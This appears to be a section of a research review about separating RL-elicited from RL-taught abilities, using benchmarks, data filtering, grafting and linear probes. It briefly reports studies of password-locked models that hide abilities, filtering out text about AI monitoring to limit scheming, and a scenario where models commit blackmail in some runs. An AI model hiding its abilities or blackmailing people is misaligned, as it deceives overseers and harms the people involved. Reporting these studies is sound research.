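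Training can also remove abilities. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the loss to problems the base model rarely solves. Because training uses a limited number of attempts, it can settle on a wrong approach before a correct one appears. The same could happen in self-play, where a model might stop considering a kind of opponent it seldom meets. A comparison should therefore count the cases the trained model can no longer handle as well as those it has learned to handle.

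These experiments provide limited evidence about pretraining. Yue and colleagues used true base models for mathematics, but for programming and visual problems they followed common practice and started with models that had already had some post-training. They also gave the base models no worked examples, so that every model would get the same prompt, and this probably understates what the base models could do. All the problems had answers that a program could check, and the models received no feedback during an attempt. Yue and colleagues suggest that training with several rounds of interaction might produce abilities they did not see in these experiments.

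### Several rounds of interaction

Competitive training usually involves several rounds, and more attempts can't always make up for having fewer rounds in each. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the nationality of a film's director. A model that doesn't know the film must first search for the director's name and then search for that person. If each attempt allows only one search, the model still has to guess, even with a thousand attempts.

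The proposed metric, PASS@(*k*,*T*), is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to *T* rounds of interaction. For the code reviewer, a round might consist of submitting a change and reading her comments. If the trained model gets five rounds with her per attempt, the base model should too, no matter how many attempts it is allowed.

Zhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions that required searching. They then tested it on 100 new questions in each of three categories. The model had 64 attempts at each question, and a question counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. In the two categories that allowed searching, the model could search up to five times per attempt.

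| Type of question | Solved before training | Solved after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without searching | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the hardest type, where the second search depends on the first, the trained model did slightly worse than the base model with a single attempt (33.5% compared with 36.3%). It did better after about four attempts, and its lead was largest at 64. Yue and colleagues saw the reverse pattern. Zhai and colleagues take their result as evidence that reinforcement learning extended what the model could do.

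The numbers are too small to support that conclusion firmly. Only six of the hardest questions changed status. If training had made no difference, each change would have been equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed five to one would be 2 × (6 + 1)/64, or about 0.22. Pooling the two types of search question gives ten gains and two losses, and the chance of a split at least that uneven arising by luck is about 0.04. This is better evidence, although pooling after seeing the results weakens it. The mathematics questions, which played no part in the training, had three gains and three losses.

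Sixty-four failures also don't show that a model can't solve a question. If its success rate is *p*, it fails all 64 attempts with probability (1 − *p*)⁶⁴, which is 5% when *p* is about 4.6%. The starting model might therefore solve some of the five gained questions about once in 22 attempts. Zhai and colleagues define an expansion of capability as solving a problem that the starting model can't solve with any number of attempts, but no finite sample can establish that it can't.

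The comparison with imitation is more convincing. A copy of the model trained to imitate expert searches on the same 200 questions solved 73 of the hardest ones. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine that the copy missed and missed one that the copy solved. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 0.02 under the same test. The training method mattered, but this result doesn't show whether the better method taught anything new.

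Zhai and colleagues' analysis suggests that reinforcement learning mostly shifted probability toward strategies the model already used and added few new ones. If so, the gained questions are probably examples of what Li and Liu call tail reweighting.

*KARL* (2026), a paper from the software company Databricks, reports a larger effect. Databricks researchers trained GLM 4.5 Air to search large collections of documents. On a task that involved writing biomedical reports, the better of two reports from the trained model scored higher than the best of sixteen from the starting model. Sixteen is a modest number of attempts, but a lead that large is hard to explain by better reliability alone.

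Another result in *KARL* is weaker than it appears. In a different search task, the trained model sometimes solved 37.2% of the questions that the starting model had failed in all sixteen attempts. But if the starting model has a 5% chance of solving a question on each attempt, it has a 44% chance of failing sixteen times in a row, and a 56% chance of solving the question at least once in another sixteen attempts. Some of the improvement would therefore have appeared without training, and a second run of the starting model would show how much.

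Both of these search experiments started from models that had already been post-trained, so the results are evidence about what reinforcement learning added to a chat model. They do not establish what the base model could have done.

### The guessing problem

Pass@*k* works well for programming, where it's almost impossible to pass a set of tests by luck. It fails for predicting a reviewer's yes-or-no verdicts, because ten coin tosses per case will almost always include a correct answer. A base model that knew nothing about the reviewer would appear to predict her almost perfectly, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that competitive training had only elicited an inherited skill.

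The problem also affects questions with more than two possible answers. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the base model reached a pass@*k* of 100%.

One proposed measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of a model's attempts are correct. On mathematics problems that differed from those in training, the base model got at least a fifth of its attempts right on 14.9% of problems, compared with 22.7% after reinforcement learning. With the threshold raised to four-fifths, the figures were 1.1% and 12.0%. The base model could solve some of the problems occasionally but almost none reliably.

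Dragoi and colleagues also prove that pass@*k* is a weighted average of Cover@τ:

pass@*k* = ∫₀¹ *k*(1 − τ)^(*k*−1) Cover@τ dτ

As *k* grows, the weight moves toward values of τ near zero, and at *k* = 10 about 65% of it is on values below 0.1. A high pass@10 can therefore come mainly from problems that the model rarely gets right.

Cover@τ gives a low score to a model that guesses by coin toss, because such a model is right about half the time on every case and so covers almost none of them at τ = 0.8. However, a model that always gives the same answer can score well. If the reviewer approves 70% of changes, a model that always predicts approval covers 70% of cases at every threshold, even though its predictions don't depend on the changes.

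A better method is to score the probability that a model gives to each verdict, for example by averaging the surprisal of the reviewer's actual verdicts in bits. A model that always gives approval a 50% chance averages 1 bit per verdict. A model that always gives 70%, her overall approval rate, averages 0.88 bits. A model must average less than 0.88 bits to show that it can predict which changes she will approve.

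Correlation, which Shapira and colleagues used, is less strict than surprisal. A model that gives approval a probability of 0.9 whenever the reviewer approves and 0.8 whenever she rejects has a perfect correlation with her verdicts, although it always rates approval as more likely than rejection. But surprisal can penalize a model that ranks the cases correctly but is overconfident. An experimenter can reduce this problem by rescaling each model's probabilities with the same simple rule, fitted on separate cases. The comparison then depends less on how well calibrated each model is.

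Reading a single probability from the next token gives a model no chance to reason first. If the experimenter wants to allow many attempts at reasoning, they need a way to choose among them without seeing the right answer. One option is to have the model write strategies for predicting the reviewer's decisions, such as "reject anything without tests, and otherwise expect approval if the risky edits come after the third file". A fixed scoring program tests each strategy on her dozen past reviews and picks the one that predicts them best. The experimenter then applies that strategy to all 200 new cases.

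This procedure lets the base model make many attempts without rewarding luck. Suppose it writes 100 strategies, each no better than tossing coins. At least one of them has an 86% chance of fitting ten or more of the twelve past reviews, but whichever one the program picks will get only about half of the new cases right. Pass@*k* is more lenient because it uses the correct answer to choose an attempt separately for each case.

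The scoring program must be the same for all the models, and preferably simple. If a strong language model chose the strategies, it might supply the understanding of people that the experiment was meant to measure.

### Prompts and worked examples

The wording and layout of a prompt can determine whether a base model appears to have any ability. Shapira and colleagues ended every prompt with the beginning of a structured answer, so that the model only had to fill in the decision. Without this structure, the total probability that base models gave to the possible decisions fell from about 90% to below 10%. An experimenter who had just asked the question might have concluded that base models couldn't predict people, although in these games they usually did so better than the chat models.

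Other changes to the wording made little difference. Shapira and colleagues tried ten versions of the prompt for bargaining and negotiation, including one that asked the model to predict what a human would do, and the base model was better in 959 of 1,003 comparisons. They argue that post-training leaves the relevant knowledge intact and only changes which behavior the model expects, because post-trained models do better on one-shot games and lotteries, which would be surprising if post-training had simply damaged them. The inference is reasonable, but the prompt results complicate it, because if the knowledge is still there, none of these prompts brought much of it out.

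Descriptions of a person seem to help little. Binz and colleagues added participants' details to the prompt, such as age, gender, nationality and education. The effect on predictions of their individual responses ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. For the code reviewer, a record of her past reviews would probably help more than a profile. Written advice about the task is another possible baseline, like the strategy guides that He and colleagues gave their untrained model.

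Worked examples can help by showing the model what kind of answer to give and, if they come from the reviewer, by providing information about her. To separate these effects, an experimenter can give the base model the same examples with the verdicts shuffled. If the shuffled examples help just as much, the model needed only the format. Format may also explain part of the rise in pass@*k* in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. They report that base models without examples often gave unformatted or nonsensical answers, so some of the extra attempts may have served only to produce a readable one.

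Trying many prompts adds another risk, because the best-scoring one may just be lucky. Suppose fifty prompts each have a true accuracy of 70%. On 200 cases, their scores will typically differ from 140 by six or seven. If these errors were independent, the best of the fifty would score about 155 by chance, close enough to the trained model's 156 to hide nearly all of its advantage. In practice the prompts would share many errors, so the effect would be smaller. Choosing the prompt on separate cases avoids the problem.

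### Can light fine-tuning count as elicitation?

If no prompt works, an experimenter can fine-tune the base model on a few examples. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) tested this method on models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. The researchers tried to recover the ability without the password, using each model's performance with the password as the benchmark for full recovery. Fine-tuning on four good examples worked nearly as well as using 512.

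The quality of the examples mattered more. When a weaker model supplied the examples, the fine-tuned model outperformed its teacher but didn't recover its own full ability. This shouldn't affect predictions of the reviewer, because those examples are her actual verdicts. But an experimenter could underestimate how well a base model can *act* on its predictions, because someone has to write the examples of good actions.

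Training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the performance gap, according to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*. *Bits That Count* reports that when an ability is already latent, a few bits of information in a single example are often enough to unlock much of a model's best performance.

But fine-tuning may itself teach the ability. This is a serious problem with Centaur, a model fine-tuned on an earlier collection of psychology experiments with roughly 60,000 participants. Binz and colleagues found that this fine-tuning improved its predictions of people in new kinds of experiments by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, about twice the loss they had found from ordinary post-training. With so much human data, the improvement alone can't show whether fine-tuning brought out what the model already knew about people or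 taught it a great deal more.

A model can learn less from a small set of examples. Twenty yes-or-no verdicts carry at most 20 bits of information, which is enough to pick one rule from about a million that the model can already represent, but not enough to specify a complicated rule from scratch.

How quickly performance improves is another clue. Donoway and colleagues describe a task that a model can do only after seeing an example of every part. If the reviewer had ten separate habits and each review revealed one at random, the model would need about 29 reviews on average to see them all. A model that improved sharply after three reviews could not have learned all ten habits from them. Donoway and colleagues also show that a model learns nothing from random labels that it can use on new cases, so fine-tuning on randomly assigned verdicts can serve as a control. If it helps as much as fine-tuning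 on real verdicts, the improvement comes from something like format. For the same reason, Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring progress only on the part of the text that contains the answer.

Using examples from other reviewers would prevent the model from learning this reviewer's habits during fine-tuning, but the model might still learn to predict reviewers in general, which is the skill in question. No control completely removes this possibility.

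A developer may not need to know whether fine-tuning elicited the skill or taught it. Suppose the base model predicts 140 of a code reviewer's 200 verdicts, and 155 after fine-tuning on twenty verdicts from other people, while the competitively trained model predicts 156. The twenty examples produced almost the same improvement as the competitive training. A developer who avoided competitive training to keep the skill out of the model would have gained very little protection, because anyone with the base model and twenty code reviews could produce it.

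## Removing human text or competition from training

A developer who controls the whole training process can change either stage of it, rather than only compare the trained model with its base model. The developer can pretrain a model on text with few people in it, or replace the competition with similar practice that has no opponent. Researchers call an experiment that removes one ingredient of training an *ablation*. If removing an ingredient makes the model lose its skill at predicting the code reviewer, the ingredient mattered, but it is harder to show what it contributed.

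### Four models instead of two

The natural design uses four models. Two are pretrained on text with a lot of information about people, and two on text with as little as possible. One model from each pair then goes through competitive training. The other trains with the same compute, answer format and game content, but no opponent.

In Kuhn poker, the matched run could reuse the positions that came up during competition. The prompt would tell the model its card, the bets so far and how often the other player bluffs with a jack, and training would reward the action with the higher expected value. The model would practice the same rules and arithmetic but wouldn't have to estimate how someone else plays. Without a matched run, an experimenter couldn't rule out that the competitive model had only learned to reason more carefully or give readable answers.

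These invented scores show the share of the reviewer's verdicts that each model predicts:

| Pretraining | After the matched run | After competition | Gain from competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich in people | 66% | 78% | 12 points |
| Poor in people, if the gain depends on inherited knowledge | 54% | 56% | 2 points |
| Poor in people, if it does not | 54% | 66% | 12 points |

In the middle row, competition seems to help only a model that has already learned about people from text, whereas in the bottom row it helps just as much without that text.

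The important number is the difference between the two gains, which is noisier than either gain alone. In the middle row, it is 12 − 2 = 10 points. With 200 verdicts per model and independent errors, its standard error is about 6.7 points, so chance could easily produce a difference of 10. With 2,000 verdicts per model, the standard error falls to about 2.1 points.

Collecting more verdicts doesn't reduce the differences between training runs, which can be just as large. For example, two runs of He and colleagues' hidden-role training were 16 points apart on held-out games after 180 updates. Each of the four cells therefore needs several runs, ideally with separate pretraining. The cost is probably one reason nobody seems to have published the full design for a task about people. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) proposes part of it, an experiment to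 test which kinds of pretraining text improve theory of mind.

### A new skill can need old knowledge

If competitive training adds 12 points after pretraining rich in human text but only 2 after pretraining with little of it, competition may be eliciting inherited knowledge or teaching a new skill that requires it. Similarly, a child who never learned arithmetic will gain little from an algebra course, even though the course teaches other children something new.

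Suppose competition teaches a model to infer from a person's past decisions what they tend to overlook. A model that has never read about people overlooking things might never guess well, leaving no good guesses for the reward to reinforce. Removing the text would then prevent the model from learning the skill through competition, just as it would remove a skill taught directly by the text.

An experiment with arithmetic problems shows how this can happen. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. They measured difficulty by the number of operations in the solution. The same calculation could appear in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school.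 They counted a solution as correct only if every step and the final answer were right, so a lucky guess was unlikely to count.

Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on problems of 2 to 20 operations in one setting, A, and only two-operation problems in another, B, varying the number of B problems. All the models then received the same reinforcement learning on problems of every length, half from each setting. When B made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models failed to transfer their skills to B. With 1%, they learned to solve even 20-operation problems there. The largest improvement they report is 60% in pass@128.

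So the gain depended heavily on pretraining, much as in the middle row of the table. But no model had seen a problem in B with more than two operations before reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning must have extended the short steps learned in B, probably with the help of procedures learned in A. Correct solutions to the shorter problems mostly followed patterns from A, while more of the correct solutions to problems with 11 to 20 operations had a structure of their own.

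Researchers therefore have to pair an ablation with a base-model comparison, to check whether the model with rich pretraining could already reach 78% within a fair budget.

### The same game can be too easy or too hard

A low gain after poor pretraining can also mean that the game was too difficult for that model. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model on problems of 2 to 10 operations and then applied reinforcement learning at different levels of difficulty. On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised first-attempt accuracy but never pass@128. When they trained on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, pass@128 rose on those problems and on problems of 15 to 20 operations. The largest gain was 42%. Training on problems far beyond the model's range did not produce such gains.

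Kuhn poker might be the right difficulty for a model with rich pretraining but too hard for one with almost no concept of an opponent. An experimenter should therefore use games ranging from very easy to hard and compare each model's best gain.

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) varied the starting point by applying reinforcement learning to checkpoints saved while they pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens. When applied after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised first-attempt accuracy on grade-school mathematics from about 2% to about 18%. Some runs from checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens did not improve. The reported figures exclude those runs, so they overstate the gain to expect from starting this early.

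Starting competitive training from different checkpoints of one pretraining run varies what the model has inherited, without a new pretraining run for each starting point. But an early checkpoint has been trained on less of everything, including grammar, facts and code, as well as people. If competition helped a late checkpoint more, any of these differences could be the reason.

Another comparison by Bansal and colleagues comes closer to changing one kind of knowledge. Reinforcement learning only modestly improved their 1-billion-parameter model on harder, competition-style mathematics. They pretrained a second model of the same size with 10 billion extra tokens, mostly mathematics and reasoning, and a third with 4 billion parameters on the original text. The larger model was better before reinforcement learning but gained little more from it than the original did, while the model with the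 extra text gained much more. General ability alone therefore doesn't explain how much a model benefits from reinforcement learning. A similar experiment on knowledge of people could add 10 billion tokens of fiction and conversation to one model's pretraining and 10 billion tokens of other text to a control's. The mathematics experiment lacked that control, so some of the effect could come from having more text of any kind.

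The training between pretraining and competition also has to be the same for every model. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a checkpoint improved both first-attempt accuracy and pass@32 on grade-school mathematics. When the model had first imitated worked solutions, reinforcement learning still improved first-attempt accuracy but slightly reduced pass@32. The same reinforcement learning can therefore appear to add new capability or to elicit existing capability, depending on the training that came before it.

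Both studies concern reasoning tasks, not people, so they don't show how much text about people a model needs before competition helps. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) suggests where to start looking. It tracks, at checkpoints throughout pretraining, how well models handle stories in which a character has a false belief. Only OLMo2 7B and 13B, two open models, improved toward the end of the first stage of pretraining. An experimenter could start competitive training just before and just after that improvement, although the 1-billion-parameter model in the mathematics experiments is probably too small for this. Part of the improvement may be only a change in which answer the model favored, because the 13B model's sudden gains on some false-belief stories coincided with sudden losses on some true-belief stories.

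### Taking people out of the text

Building the models with poor pretraining requires removing information about people from an enormous body of text. Novels, conversations and arguments obviously contain it, but it appears almost everywhere. Even a code comment such as "ugly, but Priya wants this merged before the demo" contains a desire, a deadline and an apology to a future reader. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), which tested 41 open models, finds that training on the statistical patterns of language can be enough to make a model sensitive to beliefs that a story only implies, though no model fully accounted for the effect seen in humans.

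Filtering works well for narrow subjects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. They first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. In one version, they removed all of these, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In another, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last part of training and put the harmless ones back. The filtered models did poorly on questions about the removed subject, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

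A similar list for people would have to include words like "thinks", "wants" and "promised", and would flag a large share of all text. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works against precise knowledge found in a small subset of documents, but not against broad tendencies such as toxicity. Knowledge of people includes many facts, but a model can learn them from almost any kind of document, so filtering would probably be ineffective here too.

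Filters can remove a phrase and keep the rest of the document. Rathi and Radford (2026, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*) hid individual medical tokens during training to make models bad at medicine but good at biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text so badly that an unfiltered model could have matched it with about 1/7,000 of the training compute. When they filtered whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

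But a model can learn a lot from small remnants. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. Suppose text about people makes up 30% of a training corpus, and a filter removes 90% of it. The rest would still make up about 4% of the filtered corpus, which is more than the 1% that was enough in the arithmetic experiment. If competition then added 12 points after both kinds of pretraining, the "poor" model might have inherited enough knowledge of people from the remaining text. Several levels of filtering would be more informative than two because they could reveal how much text is enough.

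A stricter filter creates the opposite problem, because it damages abilities that the experimenter wants to keep. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured this damage for medicine using models' loss on the correct answers to exam questions, which is higher when a model gives those answers lower probability. In a model with about 1 billion parameters, filtering out medical documents raised the loss by 1.27 on medical questions, by 0.44 on biology, because it is so close to medicine, and by 0.03 on other subjects. For knowledge of people, the closest subject may be language itself. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) presents evidence that language models' theory of mind is functionally integrated with their pragmatic reasoning, the ability to understand what a speaker means beyond the literal words. A model without this ability will have trouble following instructions, including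 the rules of a game.

Removing a narrower set of text would be more practical. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering out text about AI evaluation and monitoring to limit a model's ability to scheme, though they didn't test this. An experimenter could similarly remove only text about code review. The results would show whether competition depends on knowledge of reviewers, but not how much it depends on knowledge of people in general.

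### Keeping everything else equal

The model with poor pretraining should, as far as possible, differ from the other only in what it knows about people. O'Brien and colleagues kept the total amount of training the same by training their filtered models on some documents twice. In the last part of training, they also replaced some of the removed documents with harmless scientific ones to keep the share of science similar.

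To check whether the subject of the removed text matters, a control pretraining run should remove an equal amount of text on other subjects, such as geology and chemistry. If competition adds 2 points after text about people is removed and 11 after text on geology and chemistry is removed, the loss of data alone can't explain the difference. The text removed in the control should be similar in quality and variety to the text about people, because removing a million repetitive product descriptions would hardly affect any model.

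The models should also have similar general ability when competition begins. If the filtered model is worse at grammar, arithmetic or following rules, the experimenter can compare it with an earlier checkpoint of the unfiltered model that has the same scores. But if understanding people is part of what makes a model good at language, matching the models on language ability removes some of the difference under study. It is safer to report the result both with and without matching.

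Equal compute needs some arithmetic, because a single reinforcement learning problem involves several long attempts. Zhang and colleagues convert reinforcement learning into an equivalent number of ordinary training tokens:

*T* ≈ (5/3) × *N* × *r* × *L*

Here *N* is the number of problems, *r* is the number of attempts at each, and *L* is the length of an attempt in tokens. The factor 5/3 probably accounts for reinforcement learning having to generate and score text as well as learn from it. With 6 attempts of 2,048 tokens, each problem takes as much compute as about 20,500 tokens of ordinary training. A match that lasts many turns takes more compute than a single decision from the same game, so training both models on the same number of problems would not equalize their compute.

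The opponents can also undo the filtering. Glarou and Jaggi found that their filtered 1-billion-parameter model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical articles, or about one for every 200,000 tokens in its pretraining, to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering withstood training on up to 300 million tokens, but they tested knowledge with exam questions. A model can probably get much better at predicting medical articles just by learning how they are written.

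A filtered model that plays against an ordinary language model is exposed to arguments and excuses that its opponent learned to write from human text. Single-seat training against Gemma, which gave He and colleagues better held-out results than self-play, would have this problem. Self-play avoids it, but then the filtered model's opponent also has little knowledge of people, while the unfiltered model's opponent is more humanlike. Simple programmed opponents, like those Xie and colleagues used for hide-and-seek, would be the same for both models and would introduce no human text.

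Glarou and Jaggi actively suppressed medical knowledge throughout pretraining by periodically adjusting the model to make medical text less probable. This raised the number of tokens needed to recover the knowledge from about 100,000 to 2.1 million. The method would make it harder for a filtered model to relearn what was removed, but the loss on biology also rose more, by 0.59 instead of 0.44.

Some developers may eventually stop training in separate stages. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, mixed ordinary text with a model's own rewarded attempts in one continuous process. The two-by-two design would still work, because the experimenter could remove a source of data instead of a stage, but would also have to keep the timing of each source equal.

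### Adding beliefs instead of removing them

Pretraining several models from scratch is expensive, and each needs its own post-training. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, describe a cheaper method called *grafting*. They fine-tune the base model on synthetic documents that describe some belief or behavior and record how its parameters change. Then they add that change to a model that has already been through post-training:

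grafted model = post-trained model + (base model after the documents − base model)

The result approximates a model trained on the documents before post-training, without repeating post-training. The same change can be added to any later checkpoint.

The usual shortcut is to train the post-trained model on the documents directly, as Højmark and colleagues did to teach o3 what its grader rewarded. Nutter and colleagues found that this can make a model distinguish less sharply between real things and unrelated made-up ones. In Qwen3-14B, the gap between belief in the two fell from 87 points to 31 after direct training, but only to 70 after grafting. Both methods installed the intended beliefs almost completely, but the beliefs had less effect on behavior in some grafted models. On a 100-point scale of how strongly responses showed the intended behavior, Llama-3.3-70B averaged 43 after grafting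 and 75 after direct training.

In the code reviewer example, an experimenter could write documents about an invented habit, such as reviewers at a certain company reading the last file first, and use them to teach the habit to both the competitively trained model and the model from the matched run. If both models recalled the habit equally well but only the competitively trained one used it to predict verdicts, competition would have made that model better at using what it knows about people, or more inclined to use it.

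Grafting could also help with the problem of prerequisites, because an experimenter can supply the same knowledge before or after competition. The experimenter would train one copy of the base model on the documents and then in competition, and train another in competition before adding the graft. If only the copy trained on the documents first predicted the reviewer well, the model probably needed the knowledge to learn from competition. If both copies did well, it needed the knowledge only when making predictions.

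A graft added late in training can behave quite differently from knowledge that was there from the start. In one test, Nutter and colleagues used a scenario that tempts a model to commit blackmail. Their model had 120 billion parameters, and other researchers had trained it on documents about good values. After later training to follow instructions, it committed blackmail in 31.5% of runs, compared with 37% for a model that never saw the documents. When the same values were grafted on after the instruction training, the rate was only 1.2%. The instruction training had removed most of the documents' effect, but the graft never went through that training. A grafted belief about reviewers might likewise look stronger than one that had survived competitive training.

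Removing knowledge by grafting is much harder than adding it. Training on documents that repeat a new belief makes the model more likely to produce that belief, but no document can erase what the model has learned about people overlooking things. Documents denying that people overlook things would teach a competing claim without removing the original one.

Subtracting a parameter change instead of adding it wouldn't solve the problem. If the base model has already learned that reviewers skim long changes, it will predict documents about skimming well, so training on them will barely change its parameters in that respect and leave almost nothing to subtract. Knowledge of people also comes from so many kinds of text that no small set of documents would capture it.

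Methods that remove knowledge after pretraining also tend to leave much of it recoverable. Rathi and Radford compared one such method with their token filter in models of 1.8 billion parameters. The model that had learned medicine and then "unlearned" it needed one-thirteenth as many medical tokens to recover as the model trained without them. Grafting is therefore better suited to testing specific beliefs about people than to creating a model with little knowledge of them.

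### Agents with no human data at all

Before language models became common, researchers often trained game-playing agents from scratch with no text, which is the extreme case of poor pretraining. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to test what such agents learn about people. Two cooks share a kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then plate and serve it. Both players receive the same reward, so the self-play was cooperative.

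The researchers trained some agents only with copies of themselves or with a population of similar agents. For comparison, they recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and built a simple program that imitated human play. They then trained another agent with that program as its partner.

The agents trained without human data did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with a second imitation of human play, built from separate recordings. In games with 60 real people, the agent that had practiced with a human imitation scored higher than both kinds of self-taught agent in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent had learned to use only the top one, and it would wait for soup from that pot while its human partner filled the other.

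Carroll and colleagues also used each agent's own choices as predictions of what the human players would do. The self-taught agents predicted people poorly, while the programs that imitated human play did reasonably well. This is direct evidence that an agent trained by self-play without human data can model copies of itself well but people poorly. The agents weren't trained to make predictions, though, so the result doesn't rule out that they could have learned to predict people.

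By 2019, self-play had nevertheless produced agents that played impressively against human experts at Go and StarCraft. Carroll and colleagues propose that this was possible because competition hides a bad model of people. In one of their examples, an agent in a competitive game expects its opponent to play perfectly and plans for a payoff of 3. When the human makes a mistake, the agent gets 7. In the cooperative version, the agent expects its partner to choose the best option, for a payoff of 8, but the human chooses differently and the agent gets 1. An experimenter should therefore test how well the four models predict the reviewer, because a test of winning could miss the difference.

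Practice with human imitations may also have helped because they were less predictable than a copy of the agent, so the agent met a wider range of situations. That benefit would have little to do with people. Carroll and colleagues thought variety was unlikely to be the full explanation, since training with a population of agents also adds variety and didn't solve the problem. But they allowed that much more varied training might recover most of the lost performance.

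A later experiment, described in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), supports that possibility. An agent trained with varied self-play partners in varied environments did better than earlier methods in games with 73 people. So even a gain in games with people can come from learning to cope with unfamiliar partners in general, without learning anything specific about humans.

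## Probes and comparisons of internal features

Two models can predict a code reviewer equally well for different reasons, and testing their predictions may not reveal the difference. Researchers with access to the models' internals can look for it there. If the competitively trained model stores information about the reviewer in the same form as the base model, it probably inherited that form.

### How a linear probe works

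At each layer, a language model turns every token into a list of several thousand numbers, its activations. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers to estimate some quantity. If the quantity is whether a reviewer skims long changes, the estimate is

P(skims) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* holds one weight per activation, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1.

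To fit the probe, an experimenter could invent a few thousand reviewers, some of whom skim, and give the model each reviewer's past reviews and a new change. The experimenter saves the activations at the last token before the model answers, then keeps the language model frozen and adjusts *w* and *b* until the probe assigns high probability to the correct labels. The experimenter then tests the probe on reviewers not used in the fitting.

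Suppose a probe fitted on the base model identifies skimmers 80% of the time, and does almost as well on the activations of the competitively trained model without any refitting. This suggests that the trained model inherited its representation of how reviewers read. If the aim is to explain the model's skill, the argument has two premises:

- The model worked out how the reviewer reads, and the probe only reads off the result. But a probe is itself a small learner, so it may do the inference from reviews that the model merely stored.
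- The trained model uses this information when it predicts her or acts. But activations contain a great deal that never affects the output.

If a probe fails to transfer between the two models, that doesn't by itself show that competition created a new representation, because training can also change the coordinates in which a model stores existing information.

### Strategies, cards and roles

Sobotka and colleagues fitted probes to three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, in three kinds of game. In repeated two-action games, one probe estimated how often a fixed opponent played each action, from a history of up to 30 rounds. Another estimated the game's Nash equilibrium, the pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own. A probe also estimated an opponent's hidden card in a version of Kuhn poker with three players, 20 cards and three rounds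 of betting.

The third game was The Chameleon. Three of the four players know which of 16 words is secret, and the fourth, the chameleon, doesn't. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they all vote on who the chameleon is. The researchers tried to read both the chameleon's identity and the secret word from the models' activations.

They also asked the models to state each of these five quantities. The internal estimates were more accurate than the stated answers in four cases, which fits the poor stated beliefs in hide-and-seek. The exception was the secret word, for which they didn't train a probe. They used a cruder method instead, comparing the model's activations with its stored representations of the candidate words.

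The comparison favors the probes because they learned from many labeled games, while the models had no such training. In poker, for example, a probe could learn from the labels that players who bet 50 chips usually hold high cards, even if the activations contained only the bet.

To check whether the probes were doing the inference, Sobotka and colleagues trained a linear predictor directly on the raw game information, such as past actions and payoffs. It was nearly as good as the probe at estimating the opponent's strategy, which is close to a count of past actions. But it did no better than chance at predicting the Nash equilibrium or which of two described types the opponent was, while the probe did well above chance on both. So the activations contained more than a copy of the prompt. This control covered only Llama in the two-action games, so the objection about poker still stands. A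 linear predictor is also a weak baseline because it can't combine its inputs in complicated ways, which even an untrained network does to some extent. A probe fitted to a network with random parameters would be a stricter control.

A second check measured how many bits it takes to transmit the opponents' types to someone who has the activations and learns to decode the types from them along the way. A probe that has to learn the whole inference makes many early mistakes, which lengthen the message. At the best layer, the activations cut the message length by a factor of 1.85 for Llama, 1.82 for Qwen and 1.20 for gpt-oss. This supports the view that the larger models had done much of the inference themselves.

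The appendix repeats some of these tests on base models, but only for Qwen3 8B and 14B, because the developer never released the 32B base model. The base models showed the same pattern, with internal estimates usually more accurate than stated ones and accuracy falling when the inference required several steps. Readable information about an opponent therefore doesn't require post-training, let alone competitive training. But Sobotka and colleagues didn't apply a probe trained on one model to another or test a competitively trained checkpoint, so the result doesn't show that two checkpoints store the information in the same way.

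### Better play from old information

The models would have earned more in about 95% of the two-action games by acting on the decoded strategy. That figure includes tiny gains, because a model that chooses the better action 90% of the time earns slightly less than one that always chooses it. Average payoffs are more informative. By that measure, Llama's own play covered 34.4% of the distance from random to optimal play, while best replies to the decoded strategy would have covered about 97%.

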